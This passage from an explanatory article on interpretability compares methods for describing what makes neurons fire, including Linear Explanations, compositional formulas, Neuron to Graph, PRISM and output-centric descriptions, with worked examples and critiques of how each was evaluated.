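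| Firing frequency and mean when active | How often does the neuron fire, and how strongly when it does? | 20%, 5 |
| Standard deviation | How far are activations from the mean, typically? | 2 |
| Skewness | Are the extreme values mostly above the mean or below it? | 1.5 |
| Kurtosis | Do rare extreme values account for much of the variance? | 3.25 |
| Quantiles | What level do the strongest 10 per cent or 1 per cent of activations reach? | Median 0, 90 per cent quantile 5 |
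| Histogram | Do the activations form separate groups, and how large are they? | 80% at 0, 20% at 5 |
| Activation range (τ = 2.5) | Which values are typical of a concept, if its activations are roughly normal? | −4 to 6, which is misleading here |
| Plot of every activation, linked to the text | Which inputs produce each group? | Whatever contexts the 5s have in common |

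## Descriptions that name several causes of firing

A histogram can show that a neuron's activations fall into groups, but not what the contexts in each group have in common. A short label usually describes only the group with the highest activations. Several methods try to cover more of the range by naming more than one cause of firing. The resulting descriptions are longer, so they take more effort to read and can fit the data by chance.

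### How much the top activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They zeroed the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the change in loss and accuracy on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. A channel's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting with the highest-activation image.

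| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 to describe a neuron, and another method, MILAN, uses the top 15.

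The experiment probably overstates how much the weak activations mean. In a sum of absolute values, thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones, even if the tiny ones share no pattern. Setting a channel to zero also disturbs the network on any image where the channel normally has a moderate output. Still, a description based on 15 images leaves most of a channel's effect unexamined.

### Weighted sums of concepts

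Oikarinen and Weng's own method, Linear Explanations, predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts. The fitting has four steps:

1. For every image and every concept, estimate the probability that the image contains the concept. The estimates come from human labels or from SigLIP, the model that matches texts to images. The SigLIP version can choose among 8,438 concepts.
2. On 70 per cent of the images, fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation from all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
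3. Build a short list. Try the ten unused concepts with the largest weights, add the one that most improves the correlation on another 10 per cent of the images, refit the weights without the penalty, and repeat. Stop at ten concepts, or when no candidate adds at least 0.02 to the correlation.
4. Score the result on the remaining 20 per cent.

For one neuron in the last block of ResNet-50, the version with human labels produced two concepts and a constant:

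predicted activation = 2.45 · P(decapod crustacean) + 1.30 · P(wind instrument) + 0.47.

For a photograph labelled as a lobster, the first probability is 1 and the second 0, so the prediction is 2.92. For a saxophone it is 1.77, and for a photograph of neither it is 0.47. If a model instead estimates the probabilities as 0.8 for the lobster and 0.1 for the saxophone, the prediction is 1.96 + 0.13 + 0.47 = 2.56.

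These predictions are still averages. When no image has both labels, least squares sets each prediction to the mean activation of its group, so 2.92 is the average over crustaceans in the fitting data. The neuron's strongest activations are above 5.9, and the formula can't show which images produce them. The formula improves on a single label by including wind instruments, and on a full table of class means by being short enough to read.

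These are the average correlations between predicted and real activations on held-out images. CLIP-Dissect, which gives one concept per neuron, was the best earlier method in the comparison.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, human labels | Linear, SigLIP | Concepts per neuron (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
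| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

A correlation of 0.38 explains 14 per cent of the variance. The ablation score on ResNet-50 was only 0.07, though no earlier method exceeded 0.02. The scoring also favoured the SigLIP version, because a related SigLIP model simulated the activations. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model as the simulator instead, the SigLIP version's correlation on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 0.19 to 0.17.

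A short description doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is simple. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons in the two ViT models either respond to one clear concept or fit no concept well, and the search stops early in both cases.

The method is most useful for neurons whose weaker activations have a different cause from their strong ones. For example, neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, but earlier methods reported only the snow.

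A weighted sum can't express that two conditions must hold together. Suppose that the neuron in the running example outputs 5 on A only after a comma, and that one token in five follows a comma, whether it is A or B. The best weighted sum is −0.5, plus 1 if the token is A, plus 2.5 if it follows a comma:

| Token | Predicted after a comma | Real | Predicted elsewhere | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
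| A | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

This explains 56 per cent of the variance, compared with 11 per cent for the token alone. Adding "A after a comma" as a separate concept would raise the figure to 100 per cent, but someone would first have to think of putting that combination on the list.

### Logical formulas

The formula "A AND after a comma" describes this neuron exactly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for such formulas automatically. They first label each activation as active or inactive. In their image experiments, a location counts as active if its activation is in the neuron's top 0.5 per cent. They then score single concepts against these labels by intersection over union. They extend the ten best with further concepts, using AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

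Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average intersection over union was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, among others, and excludes football fields and railings. A person would probably summarise it as "sports fields, except for football".

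They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula alone doesn't show whether a combination is meaningful. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" share vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for these, so the formula looks like a list of unrelated objects.

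AND keeps only the locations where both concepts are present, so it is useful only where labels overlap. AND NOT keeps the locations that have the first concept but not the second. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) works out these effects for each operator. The images therefore need detailed annotation. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method requires datasets with marked object outlines and applies mainly to convolutional neurons.

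Mu and Andreas adapted the method to text by using words and parts of speech as concepts. They studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a neuron as active whenever its output was above zero. The formula for unit 473 had an intersection over union of 0.586, far above the scores for the image neurons, although they called the neuron's function unclear. The formula matches most pairs whose first sentence contains a noun. The score is probably high because the neuron is active on many of the pairs. The score of a formula that is always true equals the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so reports of intersection over union should include that share. In the image experiments, the share was only 0.005.

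The text scores kept rising beyond a length of 30, and some of that rise could be due to chance. Suppose a neuron is active on a random 5 per cent of 10,000 sentence pairs, and the search can choose among 4,000 words that each occur in five pairs. By chance, about five of the words will occur in at least three active pairs, and another 86 will occur in two. Joining the best 30 words with OR gives a score of about 0.11 on these pairs and 0.01 on new ones.

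*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating the groundedness of their explanations. But Mu and Andreas did run one relevant test, in which they used the formulas to guide insertions of words or image patches into inputs and changed the model's predictions in predictable ways.

### A separate formula for each band

The threshold removes all information about how strongly the neuron fires. The earlier example neuron has an activation of 9 in each of 10 contexts about rivers, 3 in each of 90 about money and 0 in the other 900. "River OR money" matches every active context, but as a yes/no prediction it explains only 78 per cent of the variance in activation. A weighted sum with 9 for rivers and 3 for money explains all of it.

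La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, keep the formulas but fit a separate one to each band of activation. A location counts as active for a band only if its activation falls within that band. For the neuron above, the formula would be "money" for the middle band and "river" for the top one. The method can also find concepts that produce only moderate activations, which a single high threshold would miss.

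Each band still records only whether an activation falls inside it, so differences in strength within a band are lost. The lowest band usually contains most of the data and is hard to describe informatively. In the running example, the neuron outputs 0 in 90 per cent of cases, so "A OR B" scores 0.9 for that band even though it covers every case. Oikarinen and Weng, whose method competes with this one, object that five bands with 15 concepts in total are rather hard to understand.

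### The words before a token

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) records which earlier words must come before a given word for a neuron in a language model to fire on it. The method starts from texts on which the neuron fires strongly. In one of the paper's graphs, a neuron fires on "except" when certain words, such as "everyone", come before it. (One passage in the paper reverses the two words.) The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the method might produce a path in this graph.

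1. **Prune.** In "we had fun and everyone came except", the activation on "except" is 8. The method starts from "except" alone and adds earlier words one at a time until the activation is at least half of that. "Came except" gives 1.5 and "everyone came except" gives 6, so it stops there.
2. **Measure importance.** It replaces each earlier word with a blank. Without "came" the activation is 5.7, so the importance of "came" is 1 − 5.7/6 = 0.05. Without "everyone" it is 1.2, which gives 0.8. (The printed formula has this fraction upside down, which would make important words negative.)
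3. **Vary.** A small language model suggests replacements for "everyone", such as "nobody". The method keeps those that leave the activation at 3 or more.
4. **Store the path.** The graph now contains "except", preceded by any word, preceded by "everyone" or one of its replacements. Each path also stores its activation as a share of the neuron's maximum.

To predict an activation, the text is matched against the graph's stored paths, working backwards from a token. "Everyone agreed except" matches, but "everyone in the office except" doesn't, because three words separate "everyone" from "except" instead of one. The drawn graph leaves out the unimportant words, so it looks more general than the version used for prediction. This matters for a neuron in layer 4 that needs both "category: reptiles" and "idae", the ending of many family names in zoology, at varying distances. The drawing shows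 this dependence, but by the paper's description the stored paths match only distances that occurred in the examples.

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model, using ten texts that strongly activated the neuron, and tested each graph on ten others. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half of its maximum.

| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
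|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| First | Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| First | Token plus five earlier tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Last | Neuron to Graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Last | Token lookup | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Last | Token plus five earlier tokens | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The lookup table in this comparison stores each token's highest activation. For the neuron in the running example, it would predict firing on every A. A table of averages would predict a fifth of the maximum on A, so it would never predict firing.

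The graphs beat both alternatives in every layer, but they do much worse in deeper layers, where neurons respond to themes that many different words can express and that exact words capture badly. The test texts all came from the 20 that activated each neuron most, so the scores don't show how often the graphs wrongly predict firing on ordinary text. The model's activation function was designed to make neurons easier to interpret, which probably improved the scores too. When a neuron has unrelated causes, its graph tends to split into separate pieces. One graph had separate pieces for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

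### Several descriptions in ordinary language

Most recent methods use a language model to write the description, and most of those still produce one per neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey this work and list 11 studies that use simulation scores. Only three tested what happens to the model's output when someone changes the activation. Feldhus and Kopf recommend more causal tests, and descriptions that distinguish between levels of activation.

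*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) presents a method that gives each neuron five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent by activation, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. If all five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably has one cause of firing.

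PRISM selects excerpts of 512 tokens by their mean activation, so an excerpt with a single activation of 50 and zeros elsewhere ranks below one with 0.2 at every token. It also clusters excerpts by meaning, which may not match the cause of firing. A neuron that fires after commas could get clusters about cooking, sport and law. PRISM uses only the top 1 per cent and attaches no activation level to its descriptions, although the survey suggests it as a way to capture differences between levels.

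To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generated texts that fit it and calculated the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a control text does. A probability of 0.5 is chance level. As a check, they paired neurons with descriptions written for other neurons.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, descriptions assigned to the wrong neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

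The single descriptions by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64 on the same test. The paper presents PRISM's 0.85 as a clear improvement, but that score counts only the best of five descriptions per neuron. Five descriptions of the wrong neurons reach 0.65 when scored the same way. Comparing averages is fairer, and PRISM's average of about 0.65 is level with the older method. Each description has its own test texts, so all five should score well if they all name real causes. The gap between PRISM's best and average scores suggests that many neurons received one or two good descriptions and several poor ones.

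### What the neuron does to the output

All these methods describe when a neuron fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes how the neuron affects the model's next word. One of its methods multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a score for each token, then lists the tokens that score highest and lowest. The other fixes the activation at a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list.

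Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. For the output test, a language model used the description to pick which of three sets of texts had been generated while the neuron was amplified, a choice it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

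For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on top-activating examples passed the input test in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 71 and 74 per cent for the two output-based methods. The output-based descriptions usually did better on the output test. For one set of sparse-autoencoder units in Gemma-2, they passed that test in 57 and 55 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for the example-based descriptions. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

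A description of what makes a unit fire can differ from a description of what the unit promotes. One unit fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it helps the model to write "trade war" or "bidding war". In a manual check of 100 units that had passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41 units and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, they complemented each other or the output description was more general.

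Output descriptions can also help with units that seem never to fire, whose lookup tables contain only zeros. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output tokens that activated 62 per cent of the apparently dead units from one part of Gemma-2, but only 9 per cent of those from another.

However, the output weights don't show the sign of the activation. The neuron in OLMo-7B whose weights promote "again" has a negative activation in at least two thirds of cases, and in those cases it suppresses "again". *GLUScope* therefore keeps separate records for each of the four sign combinations of x_gate and x_in. Gerstner and Schütze store how often each combination occurs, along with the average, the extremes and 16 text examples for each of four quantities (x_gate, its Swish value, x_in and the activation). All the activations within a combination have the same sign, so they can't cancel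 out in the average.

This neuron's activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, but they never exceed 1.58 when both inputs are negative. When x_gate is positive and x_in negative, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious connection with "again", but the neuron may be lowering the score of "again" where another adverb fits better. The records don't include a description, so a reader has to interpret up to 256 text examples per neuron. They include ordinary activations within each combination only as part of an average.

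### Comparing descriptions of different lengths

A longer description has more chances to fit by luck. If a researcher compares a neuron with 8,438 irrelevant concepts on 200 inputs, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.27, assuming the concepts are independent. With 35,000 inputs, it will be about 0.02. In both cases the expected correlation on new inputs is zero, so scoring descriptions on held-out data removes this advantage.

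Descriptions that name more concepts have an advantage in these comparisons. Linear Explanations had twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, but it used almost five concepts per neuron instead of one. In the human evaluation in *Beyond Top Activations*, which limited both methods to one concept, its advantage was only a factor of 1.4. That study used different raters and a different selection of neurons, so the comparisons aren't exactly parallel, but the number of concepts probably explains a good part of the original gap.

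Small differences in length also affect the fit. Oikarinen and Weng tried skipping the greedy search and keeping only the concepts with the largest weights. On ResNet-50 with SigLIP, four concepts gave a correlation of 0.355 and five gave 0.377, the same as the greedy search gave with an average of 4.7 concepts. With human labels, four concepts chosen by weight did slightly better than the search did with 4.4. The search seems to adapt the length to the neuron without improving the fit at a given length.

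Some tests favour long descriptions even on new data. In their input test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take a sentence's activation to be the highest value on any of its tokens, so one word can give the whole sentence a high activation. They suspect that a long description helps because it gives the language model more ideas for test sentences. Their output test favoured shorter descriptions, perhaps because they are easier to match to a text.

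A fair comparison gives every method the same length limits, such as one, three and five concepts, or 10 and 40 words, and reports the held-out score at each limit. Scoring each neuron with descriptions of other neurons, cut to the same length, gives a chance baseline. When a method produces several descriptions, they should be scored together, because a reader won't know which one is best. If people will read the descriptions, a test should also time them and measure how well they predict activations. If they do no better with 15 concepts than with three, the other 12 may improve the measured fit but don't help readers predict activations.
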